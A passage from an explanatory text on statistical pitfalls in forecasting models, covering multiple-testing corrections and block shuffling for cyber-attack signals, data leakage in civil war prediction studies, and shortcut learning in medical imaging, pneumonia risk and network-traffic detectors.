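| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.010 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.015 | Yes | Yes |
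| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.025 | No | No |

The method accepts four signals. These include the second, which misses its own limit, because it ranks ahead of the fourth, which meets its limit. The analyst would accept five signals without any correction and only one with Bonferroni's.

This suits a first search, when the analyst plans to test the accepted signals again and can tolerate a few bad ones. The 5% is an average over many searches, so a single search can exceed it. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent, or if they tend to pass and fail together in certain ways. To cover every kind of relation between the tests, the analyst must divide the limits by the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n, where n is the number of tests. For 8,835 tests, this makes the limits about 9.7 times stricter.

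Deb and colleagues list seven correlations for endpoint malware at company B, with p-values from 0.000037 to 0.000095. If these are the seven lowest of 10,509 p-values, the limit for the seventh is 0.000033, and all seven exceed their limits. They could still pass if many other p-values were only slightly higher, because the limit rises with each position in the list.

### Shuffling the attack dates

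Both corrections start from p-values, which are themselves too low if high values tend to follow high values, as in trending series. An analyst can avoid this problem by measuring how strong the best chance correlation usually is in the data at hand. The method is to shuffle the attack dates and repeat the whole search:

1. Cut the attack record into blocks of, say, 14 days. This gives about 15 blocks in seven months.
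2. Put the blocks in random order, but leave the days inside each block as they were. Don't change the signals at all.
3. Calculate all 8,835 correlations again and write down only the strongest.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times with a new random order each time.
5. Count how often the strongest correlation after shuffling was at least as strong as the strongest one in the real data.

Suppose the strongest real correlation is 0.33, and 180 of the 1,000 shuffles produce one at least that strong. A search like this would find a correlation that strong about 18% of the time even if no signal were linked to the attacks. To pass a 5% test, the real correlation would have to be stronger than the strongest one in about 950 of the 1,000 shuffles.

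Shuffling also accounts for related tests. The signals stay in place, so two forums that resemble each other in the real data still do in every shuffle. The analyst therefore doesn't need to work out how many of the 8,835 tests are independent.

Shuffling the days in blocks keeps runs of attacks together. Company B recorded 426 malicious emails in November and only 10 in January. If many of the November emails arrived in a few bad weeks, a signal that happened to be high in those weeks would match them all. Shuffling single days would spread the emails over the seven months and make chance matches look much rarer than they are. Blocks that last a whole number of weeks also keep each day on the same weekday. If attacks and forum posts both drop at weekends, that pattern will appear in the shuffled data too, so the analyst won't mistake it for a warning.

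Longer blocks preserve longer runs but can be arranged in fewer ways. Seven blocks of about a month have only 5,040 possible orders, and many of these leave several months next to their old neighbours. Shuffling also breaks up any trend or seasonal pattern in the attacks, so the analyst has to remove both first. Otherwise, a signal that merely shared the trend would look better than it should.

### Why few attacks make this harder

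Company A recorded only 24 malicious-destination attacks in the seven months, about one every nine days. Even a real link is hard to find with so few attacks, because attackers may try constantly while only a few attempts get through.

Tavabi, Abeliuk and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in Forecasting Malicious Events from Incomplete Data*, tested how missing data affects forecasts of malicious emails at two organisations, which received averages of 2,233 and 184 a day. They removed increasing shares of the emails, either as a company's filters would or at random, and tried to forecast the next day's count of those that remained. The forecasts got worse as the filters removed more, and realistic filtering did more damage than removing the same share at random. A neural network generally beat a simpler model, but with heavy realistic filtering both had similarly high errors.

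In the mathematical model behind their study, each attempted attack has the same probability s of getting through, independently of the others. If a signal has a correlation of r with the daily number of attempts, it follows that:

correlation with successful attacks = r × √(V / (V + M(1 − s)/s))

Suppose a company faces an average of 100 attempted attacks a day, with a standard deviation of 30, and a signal has a correlation of 0.5 with the daily number of attempts. If 1% of attempts get through, or one a day, the signal's correlation with successful attacks is only 0.14. If 0.1% get through, or one every ten days, it is 0.05. In a search through 8,835 correlations, chance alone would produce many stronger ones. A correlation of 0.05 would need about 25 years of daily data to remain significant after Bonferroni's correction.

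Short records also produce the strongest correlations. The Deb and colleagues list has a maximum correlation of 0.85, for the forum with the lowest p-value, 0.000008. By the standard formula, those two figures imply only about 18 days of data, perhaps because the forum had posts on few days. With 18 days, the strongest of 10,000 chance correlations would typically be about 0.8. Another forum has a correlation of only 0.22 and a p-value of 0.000055, which implies about 340 days.

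With few attacks, one lucky hit can also decide which forecast wins. Deb and colleagues scored each month's forecasts by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In November, company A had one malicious-destination attack. A model that accounted for the day of the week caught it with five warnings and had the highest F1 score, 0.33. Two models with forum signals also caught it, but each gave six warnings, and the one extra false alarm lowered their scores to 0.29.

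In September, the model got the same score for one type of attack with each of four different forums, issuing 15 warnings and catching three of the four attacks. This suggests that the choice of forum hardly mattered. Catching three attacks was not difficult either, because a warning counted if it fell within 1.625 days of an attack, and 15 warnings spread evenly over a 30-day month would put almost every moment within a day of a warning.

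### The case that the signals are real

Goyal and colleagues reason that cyber attackers have to find a weakness, get the tools to exploit it and choose a target, and may leave traces online as they do so. This makes a forum where people trade attack tools a much more plausible indicator than a random column of numbers. The researchers also judged their signals by whether they improved forecasts, which is a harder test than a high correlation, and concluded that some did so consistently.

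*DARKMENTION* (Almukaynizi, Marin and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that looks for software flaws that hackers discuss online and warns companies about attacks that might use them. The paper tests the system on records from two large companies in the CAUSE programme and reports that, on attacks the system had not seen, F1 rose by an average of over 45% at one company and 57% at the other. Luck is a less likely explanation here because the link between signal and attack is easy to understand. The gain could still be modest, since a rise in F1 from 0.20 to 0.29 is also 45%.

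*Forecasting Cyber Attacks with Imbalanced Data Sets and Different Time Granularities* (Okutan, Yang and McConky, 2018) found that public signals could predict attacks on an organisation even when the signals had no explicit connection with it, but the result depended on the length of the time periods used. If analysts try several lengths and keep the best, they multiply the number of tests again. Trying three lengths with 285 signals and 31 lags would mean 26,505 correlations for each series.

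Deb and colleagues' results are mixed. They compared models on six series in each of seven months, and a model with a forum signal came first in 15 of the 42 comparisons. The baseline or the day-of-week model won 23 of the others. The forum signals also had an advantage, because many of them competed against only five other models. If 20 useless signals competed with five equally good alternatives, and luck affected each separately, one of the 20 would win about 80% of the time.

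For endpoint malware at company A, one forum's signal was among the five best in every month from July to November, which is hard to attribute to chance. In three of those months, though, its F1 was within 0.02 of the baseline's. A model that gives a signal little weight will make almost the same forecasts as the baseline, so it will do well in the same months. In September and November, the forum signal did better than the baseline, which was not among the five best.

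Robert Rahmer, the manager of the CAUSE programme, told Daly (2019) that the mood and volume of social media posts had shown promise by February 2019, but that such signals were weak individually. The research teams were still trying to combine them into accurate warnings. Combining weak signals makes sense if they contain different information. Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology designed a later system, *CAPTURE*, to choose lagged signals that do not repeat each other. But a signal can differ from all the others and still match the attacks by luck.

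Rahmer also said that security staff used a good deal of judgement to decide what to record as an attack, which adds noise to the data used to test every signal. IARPA and its testing team were due to report their final analysis in March 2019.

Because the CAUSE data cover two companies, an analyst could also choose a signal and a lag using only company A's attacks, then test that one combination at company B. A useless signal would have a 5% chance of passing if the attacks on the two companies were unrelated, because there is only one test. Most of the best blog keywords would probably have failed, since they differed between the companies. A keyword that failed could still be useful at company A, where the attackers may have been different, but the failure would remove the best reason to use it anywhere else.

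## Leakage: when the answer is hidden in the data

Leakage is the use of information that a real forecast would not have. It can make a worthless measurement look like the best indicator in the model. A signal that matches past attacks by luck will usually fail on held-out data, but leakage is harder to catch because it raises the score on that data too.

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) divides leakage into three categories: poor separation between training and test data, inputs that the model should not have, and test cases that differ from the cases of interest.

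### How the answer gets in

The separation between training and test data fails most obviously when researchers test a model on the cases they trained it on. It also fails when a case appears twice in the records, or when researchers use all the data to choose the inputs, as in the search for web signals of cyber attacks.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) describes a less visible form of leakage. Programs that classify text or code often give rare words more weight because they distinguish documents better. Researchers commonly calculate these weights from the whole collection, including the test documents, so the weights reflect attacks that a real detector would not have seen yet.

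Leakage often comes from records that people complete after the event. An attack database might have one row for each district and day, with columns for the weapon, the group responsible and the number of wounded. Clerks fill in these columns after an attack and leave them blank on quiet days, so a model only has to learn that a filled cell means an attack. Most developers would notice a column called "wounded", but they could easily miss a threat rating that officers raise after an attack, if the database keeps only the latest rating for each day. A model meant to forecast attacks each morning would then be trained on ratings from that evening.

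Whether an input is legitimate depends on what the forecast is for. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. A hospital could reasonably use the same input to predict strokes.

Test cases can come from a different period than the cases a model will meet in use. Arp and colleagues cite several malware detectors whose developers mixed old and new programs in training and testing. Such a detector may learn from a virus that appeared in 2019 and then be tested on a simpler relative from 2017, whereas in real use it has to recognise viruses that nobody has seen before. Splitting closely related cases between training and test data causes a similar problem. If one day of an offensive is in the training data and the next day is in the test data, the model can score well by recognising the offensive. Researchers can also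 make a test too easy by removing files that virus scanners disagree about, since a detector in real use would have to judge those too.

Unlike earlier researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan count an unrepresentative test set as leakage because it also inflates scores through associations that don't hold among the cases of interest. This is reasonable, but it makes their definition broader than the everyday meaning of the word and raises their count of affected papers.

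### Twelve studies of civil war

Kapoor and Narayanan examined forecasts of civil war to see how much damage leakage does. Political scientists had long used logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Some had begun to report that more complex models, such as random forests, did far better. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs.

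A search for papers published from 2016 to May 2021 produced 124 candidates. Only 15 of them predicted civil war and used separate test data, and researchers had shared the complete code and data for 12 of those. Kapoor and Narayanan found errors in four of the 12. These were the only four in which researchers claimed that complex models beat logistic regression, and all four had appeared in leading political science journals.

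Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues made the claim in 2016, in *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset*. Colaresi and Mahmood followed in 2017, Wang in 2019, and Kaufman, Kraft and Sen in 2019, in a paper mainly about forecasting Supreme Court decisions. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), an earlier version of the leakage study, gives the scores before and after correction, as AUROC for the first three studies and accuracy for the fourth.

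| Study | Best complex model, reported | Same model, corrected | Best logistic regression, reported | Best logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman, Kraft and Sen | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.987 | 0.972 |

After correction, logistic regression is ahead in two studies and slightly behind in the other two, even though political scientists designed those regressions to explain past wars and had not tuned them for prediction.

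### How filling a gap reveals the outcome

The first three studies mishandled missing values. Country records have many gaps, and most models need a number in every cell, so researchers fill the gaps with estimates, which is called imputation. A common method finds complete rows that resemble the incomplete one and uses their values.

Suppose analysts want to know whether carbon dioxide predicts attacks. They have four satellite readings from 2020 but none from 2021, because clouds blocked the satellite's view every time.

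| Case | Year | Attack | Carbon dioxide recorded (ppm) | Filled using the attack column | Filled with the 2020 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2020 | Yes | 418 | 418 | 418 |
| B | 2020 | Yes | 420 | 420 | 420 |
| C | 2020 | No | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| D | 2020 | No | 414 | 414 | 414 |
| E | 2021 | Yes | – | 419 | 416 |
| F | 2021 | No | – | 413 | 416 |
| G | 2021 | Yes | – | 419 | 416 |
| H | 2021 | No | – | 413 | 416 |

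If the imputation program uses the attack column, it treats E and G as similar to A and B and gives them 419, the average of 418 and 420. F and H get 413 in the same way. A model trained on 2020 learns to warn when the carbon dioxide level is above 416. When it is tested on 2021, it gets all four cases right and has an AUROC of 1, although nobody measured carbon dioxide that year.

Filling the gaps with the 2020 average gives all four cases the same value, so the AUROC drops to 0.5. A live forecast would do no better, because the attack column is still empty on the morning of the forecast.

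Muchlinski and colleagues made this mistake on a large scale. They trained on an existing dataset of civil wars and tested on newer data from African countries after 2000. But they filled in the missing values in both datasets together, and the imputation program used the column that recorded whether a war had started. More than 95% of the values in the test data were missing, and 70 of the 90 inputs had no real values there.

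The most important input to their random forest was the share of agricultural exports in a country's economy, so it looked like the best indicator of civil war. In the original records, the values for war and peace overlapped considerably, but the values the program had filled in for missing data did not overlap at all. Much of the indicator's apparent strength therefore came from the filled-in values.

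The error favoured complex models because they could pick out the filled-in values for peaceful cases, which were bunched in a narrow range. A decision tree can isolate a range by testing whether a value is above one number and below another. Logistic regression has a single weight for each input, so it can only model risk as rising or falling steadily with the value.

Kapoor and Narayanan confirmed the effect with artificial data. They created 1,000 cases of war and 1,000 of peace, with one input that was on average one standard deviation higher for war. With complete data, even the best possible model would average about 69% accuracy. They then deleted up to 95% of the input's values and filled the gaps in the training and test data together. The more values they deleted, the more accurate the random forest appeared, though its accuracy should have fallen.

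### A filled-in file spreads the error

Colaresi and Mahmood, and later Wang, used the civil war dataset that Muchlinski and colleagues had released with its missing values already filled in. They then divided it into training and test data, but by then the outcomes had influenced the inputs in both parts.

Only 17.4% of the values in this dataset had been missing, far fewer than in the African test data, but about half the values for agricultural exports had been missing. The file also listed 777 cases as peaceful although the original dataset had no record of whether a war had started.

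Kapoor and Narayanan went back to the original dataset and filled in missing values separately for the training and test data. Their corrected scores may still be too high. They call the scores a possible upper bound because a forecaster may have to handle cases one at a time, without a batch of test cases to fill in together. The program that fills in missing values also requires the outcome for every row, so information about the outcome may still have reached the test inputs.

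A second problem with Wang's study was that he divided the cases at random, so his models could train on later years than the ones they predicted. When Kapoor and Narayanan trained the models on the years before 1988 and tested them on later ones, the best logistic regression scored 0.80 and the best complex model scored 0.77.

### Inputs that recorded the war itself

Kaufman, Kraft and Sen gave their models inputs that already contained the answer. Their dataset included three other research teams' counts of civil wars in progress. It also included the rebels' aim and the war's estimated length, which were blank unless a war had started, so any value in those columns revealed that one had.

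Kapoor and Narayanan removed 13 such inputs. They kept four others, including population and income per head, but used earlier values because a war can change both within a year.

The correction lowered the best complex model's accuracy from 99.0% to 97.4%, slightly below the 97.5% achieved by a rule that forecasts war wherever there was war the year before. That rule does well because the task was to predict whether a war was under way, not whether one would start, and most wars last longer than a year. The study had compared its models with a rule that always forecasts peace, which is right 86.1% of the time.

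The corrections remove the evidence that complex models are better, but they don't prove that such models can never help. The African test data contain only 19 outbreaks of war in 896 cases. By a standard formula, chance alone would typically shift a score of 0.64 by about 0.07, so the data can't distinguish it from the 0.68 for logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan also warn that data with 95% of the values missing are a poor basis for any test.

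### Why reviewers and critics missed the errors

None of the four errors was visible in the published papers, according to Kapoor and Narayanan. Muchlinski and colleagues did not report how much of their test data was missing. Colaresi and Mahmood, like Wang, used files that looked complete because someone else had filled in the missing values. A reader would have had to examine the data and code to find that Kaufman, Kraft and Sen had included other teams' lists of wars.

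Gill (2019), writing in *Adventures in Replication* as editor of the journal that published the 2016 paper, says that its staff had rerun the analysis without finding the errors that critics later reported, including the imputation error. He adds that an article may never mention decisions about missing data.

Those critics found other faults. In *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About it*, Neunhoeffer and Sternberg (2019) could not reproduce the findings when they correctly applied cross-validation, which divides the data into several parts and, for each part, tests a model trained on the others. In *Insufficiencies in Data Material*, Heuberger (2019) checked the code for the journal and found that the supposed test on new data used predictions for cases from the training data.

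Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*, replied that a team member had posted the wrong code and later lost parts of the original. They rebuilt the test, reported similar results and stood by their findings. They also argued that logistic regression was right 98.4% of the time only because it never forecast a war, which made it useless as a warning. That criticism applies to the cut-off for issuing a warning, which a user can lower. Measured by AUROC, which does not depend on the cut-off, logistic regression ranked the cases in the corrected data about as well as the random forest.

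In their reply to critics, Muchlinski and colleagues cite the results of Wang and of Colaresi and Mahmood as support. Both used the filled-in file from the 2016 study, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. Kapoor and Narayanan later found the imputation error, which the reply does not address, in both the original code and the replacement. They thank Muchlinski, Wang and Kaufman for responding to drafts of the leakage study, but do not describe the responses.

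### How common leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan also collect reviews in which researchers report errors in their own fields. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 papers that together identify 648 affected studies in 30 fields. The university announced 32 recommended practices that month in *Science has an AI problem. This group says they can fix it*. In that article, Lyon (2024) wrote of "thousands of erroneous papers", but the list supports only hundreds.

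The total is a poor guide to how often leakage occurs, because one review of legal research contributes 156 of the 648 studies and many entries don't give the number of papers examined. Among those that do, the share of affected papers ranges from 18 of 122 in one neuroimaging review to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging. The true number of affected studies is probably higher than 648, since most reviewers read only the papers and did not check the code.

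The counts also depend on what qualifies as leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan's list gives 22 of the 30 computer security papers that Arp and colleagues reviewed, all from leading conferences, whereas its 2022 version counted all 30. Arp and colleagues looked for ten kinds of mistake and found at least three in every paper, but some of these, such as a weak baseline, are not leakage. The count for a radiology review fell further, from all 62 papers to 16.

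### What a model info sheet asks

Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers publish a model info sheet with every scientific claim based on a model's performance. The sheet has 21 questions, and the answers have to justify three claims: that the test data played no part in building the model, that every input is legitimate, and that the test cases represent the cases the scientific claim is about.

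Two of the questions are about how the researchers kept training and test data apart during preparation, and answering them would have exposed the joint imputation. For another, the researchers must justify each input, or each group of similar inputs, which would have exposed the lists of wars that Kaufman, Kraft and Sen used. Others cover duplicates, related cases, how the researchers selected the rows, and whether all the test data come from a later period than the training data.

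An analyst linking carbon dioxide to attacks would have to state when each reading became available, how any gaps were filled, and how rows were selected. If the satellite works only under clear skies, a test on days with readings would provide little evidence about cloudy days, when insurgents may behave differently.

Kapoor and Narayanan tried the sheet on the four civil war studies and concluded that it would have revealed every error. This was an easy test because they already knew the errors. They acknowledge that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data, that wrong answers could give false reassurance, and that authors and reviewers need some knowledge of machine learning.

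Leakage is especially hard to find in data that other researchers prepared. Wang could have truthfully answered that he had not filled in any missing values. To find the error, he would have had to ask how Muchlinski and colleagues had filled in the missing values in his file, and they had not released the code for that step.

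## Signals created by record-keeping and earlier decisions

Even without leakage, when every input is available at the time of the forecast, a model can learn the wrong thing because records contain traces of the equipment that produced them and of earlier decisions. For example, a hip X-ray reveals which scanner took it, and a doctor who suspects a serious injury may send the patient to a particular scanner. A model meant to detect broken bones can then score well by recognising the scanner.

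### X-rays that reveal the scanner

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, tested what models can predict from a hip X-ray alone. They gathered 23,602 X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, about 3% of them with a fracture, and trained models to predict 20 variables. One was whether there was a fracture. Five described the patient: age, sex, body mass index, pain and whether the patient had recently fallen. The other 14 described how the hospital had handled the case, such as the scanner, the department, the date and whether the order was a priority.

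The models predicted all 20 better than chance. They distinguished the two most common scanners perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. They identified priority orders with an AUROC of 0.79, about the same as the 0.78 for fractures. A model given no image, only facts about how the hospital handled the case that staff knew when they took the X-ray, predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89.

The fracture model might therefore have been detecting either broken bones or the kind of visit that often involves them. Comparing matched cases can show which. A hospital might, for example, have two scanners and send most suspected fractures to one of them.

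| Scanner | Fracture | No fracture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Outpatient clinic | 10 | 890 | 900 |

A model that ignores the bones and gives every emergency X-ray the higher score has an AUROC of 0.79 here. If we match each of the 30 fractures with one healthy hip from the same scanner, each scanner has as many healthy hips as broken ones, and the model's AUROC drops to 0.5. A model that detected the fracture itself would keep its AUROC.

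Badgeley and colleagues did this with the 207 fracture X-rays in their test data, matching them on more and more facts.

| How they chose the X-rays without a fracture | AUROC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Same age and sex | 0.76 |
| Similar on all five patient facts | 0.67 |
| Similar on patient facts and hospital handling | 0.52 |

The last score is indistinguishable from guessing. Matching on age and sex alone would not have revealed the problem, because the model relied mostly on other facts.

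Matching does not ruin every model's score. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a hip fracture model that Gale and colleagues had built with Australian data, and its AUROC stayed at 0.99. This test was less strict because there were fewer facts to match on. But Gale's team also had about twice as many training pictures, 12% of which showed fractures. They cropped each picture to the hip joint, which removes much of what identifies a scanner, and kept far more detail. Badgeley and colleagues had chosen a simple method so they could compare many models quickly. Their result with that method shows that an X-ray model can score reasonably well without detecting fractures, but it doesn't show how many models do this.

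They did not object to a program that uses such facts when it works alone. The problem arises when a doctor combines its score with what she already knows. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a fracture, and a recent fall triples the odds, which raises the chance to 25%. If the program has already inferred the fall from the picture and the doctor counts it again, she will arrive at 50%. A simulation of this double counting gave an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on the picture and the patient facts together. The loss is small, but AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so it would not reveal if every probability were too high.

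### Why training favours easy cues

Badgeley and colleagues suspected that their model relied on other facts partly because it had only 572 training images of fractures. More data may not be enough if an easy cue is nearly always right. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) worked out mathematically how a small neural network comes to prioritize such a cue.

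Their artificial data have a true rule that depends on two inputs together. For example, attacks might follow whenever exactly one of two roads is open. Knowing whether one particular road is open doesn't help predict attacks, because they follow on half the days when it is open and half the days when it is closed. A third input, such as a clerk's code, is not part of the rule but matches the outcome on 99 days out of 100. The other inputs are random.

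| First road | Second road | Attack | Clerk's code, on 99% of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | No | 0 |
| Open | Closed | Yes | 1 |
| Closed | Open | Yes | 1 |
| Closed | Closed | No | 0 |

Training starts with small random weights, and the earliest adjustments depend mainly on how well each input predicts the outcome by itself. The code has a correlation of 0.98 with the outcome and each road has a correlation of zero, so the weight on the code starts growing almost at once. The network can pick up the road rule only from accidental patterns in its starting weights, which give it a much smaller push. This push shrinks further with more inputs.

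Once the network relies on the code, it has little reason to learn anything else. The correction that each case contributes to training is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^γ)

where γ is large and positive when the network is confidently right, and negative when it is wrong. At the start γ is near zero, so every case contributes about 0.5. As the weight on the code grows, γ rises for the 99% of days when the code is right and falls for the 1% when it is wrong. In a simplified version of the analysis, the growth stops when the two groups balance, at

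γ = ln(0.99 / 0.01) ≈ 4.6

The many easy days then contribute only 0.01 each, and the few exceptions contribute 0.99 each. The average correction over all days is about 0.02, or 4% of its starting value, so the road rule grows very slowly. If the code were wrong on 10% of days, the average would be 0.18.

LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that if exceptions are rare enough, the network ends up right on nearly all the days when the cue is right and wrong on nearly all the others. This happens even with enough data for the network to have learned the true rule if there were no cue. The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. In simulations with weaker cues, the network eventually learned the true rule but kept using the cue in a separate group of its units. The proof covers a small network with artificial data, so it can't establish what happened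 inside the hip fracture model.

Large image networks may behave differently because developers often start from a network that has already learned from other pictures. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, used such networks to find out where in a network a shortcut resides. They added a digit to the corner of photographs of ten kinds of object, much like the copyright tag on the horse pictures. In 127 of every 128 training pictures, the digit identified the kind of object. They then tested the networks on pictures with random digits. ResNet-18, a widely used design, had an error rate of 25.3%, compared with 4.3% when it was trained on random digits. For VGG-11, another widely used design, the rates were 52.4% and 7.2%.

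Tsoy and Konstantinov divided four network designs into six blocks of layers, and trained some blocks on the telltale digits and others on random ones. Protecting the most important block prevented only 49% to 76% of the extra errors, depending on the design, so the shortcut was not confined to a single block. Blocks near the beginning and middle mostly picked up the digit, while later blocks stopped using the object itself.

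However, the network still held much of the information about the object. When the first five blocks were trained on telltale digits and only the last block was trained on random digits, 76% to 81% of the extra errors disappeared. This suggests that developers can repair a network with fairly little retraining if they have pictures without the shortcut. But developers who haven't noticed the digit won't know that they need such pictures.

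### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In the hip study, doctors' decisions affected the X-ray but could not affect whether the hip was already broken. When a model predicts a later event, earlier decisions can also change the outcome.

In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center wanted to lower costs by identifying pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support models*, 1995). In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues compared eight methods of predicting which patients would die. They built each model on 9,847 cases and tested it on another 4,352.

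One method in the project produced rules that people could read. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that it learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The 2015 paper does not give death rates for asthma patients with and without intensive care, so its explanation is convincing but not demonstrated.

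An invented hospital shows how the pattern can be true and still be dangerous.

| Patients | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, intensive care | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Asthma, ordinary care | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| No asthma | 9,000 | 990 | 11% |

Among all 1,000 asthma patients, 65 died, or 6.5%. A model that knows about the asthma but not the later treatment will correctly predict a risk of 6.5%, which is a weighted average:

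risk with asthma = 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%

A doctor deciding whether to send a patient home needs to know the risk of death without intensive care, which is different from the risk the model predicts. For patients with asthma in this hospital, it is at least 20%, and it may be higher because doctors probably gave ordinary care to the mildest cases. If the hospital withheld intensive care from everyone with asthma because of the model's low score, it could expect about 200 deaths instead of 65.

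Held-out data from the same hospital would not reveal the danger, because those patients received the same care. Data from another hospital would not reveal it either if doctors there also sent asthma patients to intensive care. The forecast is accurate about how many patients die under the usual treatment, which is what the records show.

That is the right question for some purposes. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a talk, calls the pattern "not necessarily right or wrong" and mentions insurance. An insurer wants to know how many customers will die given the care they normally get. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the unaltered model correct for insurers but thinks it must be repaired before doctors use it to choose treatments.

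### Repairing the asthma rule

The Pittsburgh project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUROC of 0.86 on one set of pneumonia data, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still decided not to use them on patients. If the readable rules contained the asthma pattern, the networks had almost certainly learned it too, and they might have learned others that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women may also receive more intensive treatment, which would make pregnancy look protective.

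The team chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern but has a single weight for asthma that a person can change. If the difference in AUROC reflected real patients whom the networks would have classified better, the team gave up an important benefit by taking this precaution. But nobody could have weighed that benefit against the harm from patterns that remained hidden.

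None of the possible repairs shows how likely asthma patients would be to die without intensive care. Developers can delete the asthma column, but other inputs, such as wheezing, may partly stand in for it. They can train without asthma patients, but the model then has no data on them. They can record every asthma patient as a death, but this confuses needing care with dying. They can also set the weight by hand, but the risk estimate then comes from medical judgement. Measuring the risk directly would be unethical because it would require withholding intensive care from patients who need it.

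Caruana and colleagues returned to the data two decades later with a more accurate kind of readable model. It adds up a separate effect for each input, plus effects for a few pairs of inputs, and a person can inspect or remove any of them. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had not noticed. They suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it.

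### Tests that doctors did not order

Missing test results in the pneumonia records also carried information. One input was blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, which the database recorded as zero when doctors did not order the test or assumed the result was normal. The model associated zero with a lower risk of death. No living patient has a true level of zero, so the model was using the doctors' impression that a patient looked healthy.

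The recorded heart rate was zero for 91% of patients, and nobody had a value between 40 and 120, the range that covers almost all healthy adults. Staff had apparently entered a number only when it was abnormal. If another hospital entered every heart rate, a healthy rate of 75 would fall in a range where the model had no data.

The timing of a test can predict a patient's outcome better than its result. Badgeley and colleagues cite a study by Agniel and colleagues of laboratory tests associated with patients' deaths. For 68% of these tests, the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous order predicted death better than the measured value. A doctor who orders a blood test at three in the morning is probably worried about the patient, and the time of the order reflects that worry even before the result is known.

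Policies can also create patterns in the data. In the pneumonia model, the risk of death jumped slightly just above the ages of 65 and 85. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement and changes in health insurance may explain the jump after 65. The jump after 85 may occur because doctors treat patients over that age differently, but it could also be an accident of the data. Caruana later advised readers to be suspicious of jumps at round numbers, because they almost always come from human, social or policy effects.

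### Network traffic from a test set-up

Security researchers often train detectors on network traffic that other researchers generated for the purpose, since real traffic is private and hard to label. The recordings then contain traces of how those researchers set up their computers. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) presents Trustee, a tool to help find these traces. It feeds cases to a trained model and fits a decision tree to the model's outputs. An expert can read the tree if it is small enough.

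They tried Trustee on a published neural network that detects traffic from virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt a user's connection. The network reads the first 784 bytes of each session, and its developers reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. A decision tree that used only three of those bytes matched the network's answer in every test case.

The most important was byte 49. All the recordings of ordinary traffic included a header that about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked, so the same position held different information in the two groups. In most VPN recordings, byte 49 was a code for the transmission protocol, either 6 or 17. In ordinary traffic it was part of the hardware address of a computer in the test set-up and was nearly always above 17. A detector could get almost every case right by checking whether the byte was 17 or less, without learning anything about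 VPNs.

Jacobs and colleagues then changed the three bytes in the VPN sessions to resemble ordinary traffic. The network's average F1 score stayed at 0.955, which shows that it could rely on other cues. Altering bytes 32 to 63 lowered the score to 0.856, and altering the first 128 bytes lowered it to 0.398, with results no better than random guessing. Part of this drop may have occurred because the scrambled data was unlike anything in the network's training. Still, a detector that had learned what VPN traffic looks like should have been able to use some of the remaining 656 bytes.

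Another case involved Heartbleed, a software flaw that lets an attacker make a server send back private data from its memory. A random forest trained on a popular collection of recorded attacks detected Heartbleed perfectly, but the test data contained as few as three Heartbleed cases. A detector that misses half of all such attacks would still catch all three one time in eight.

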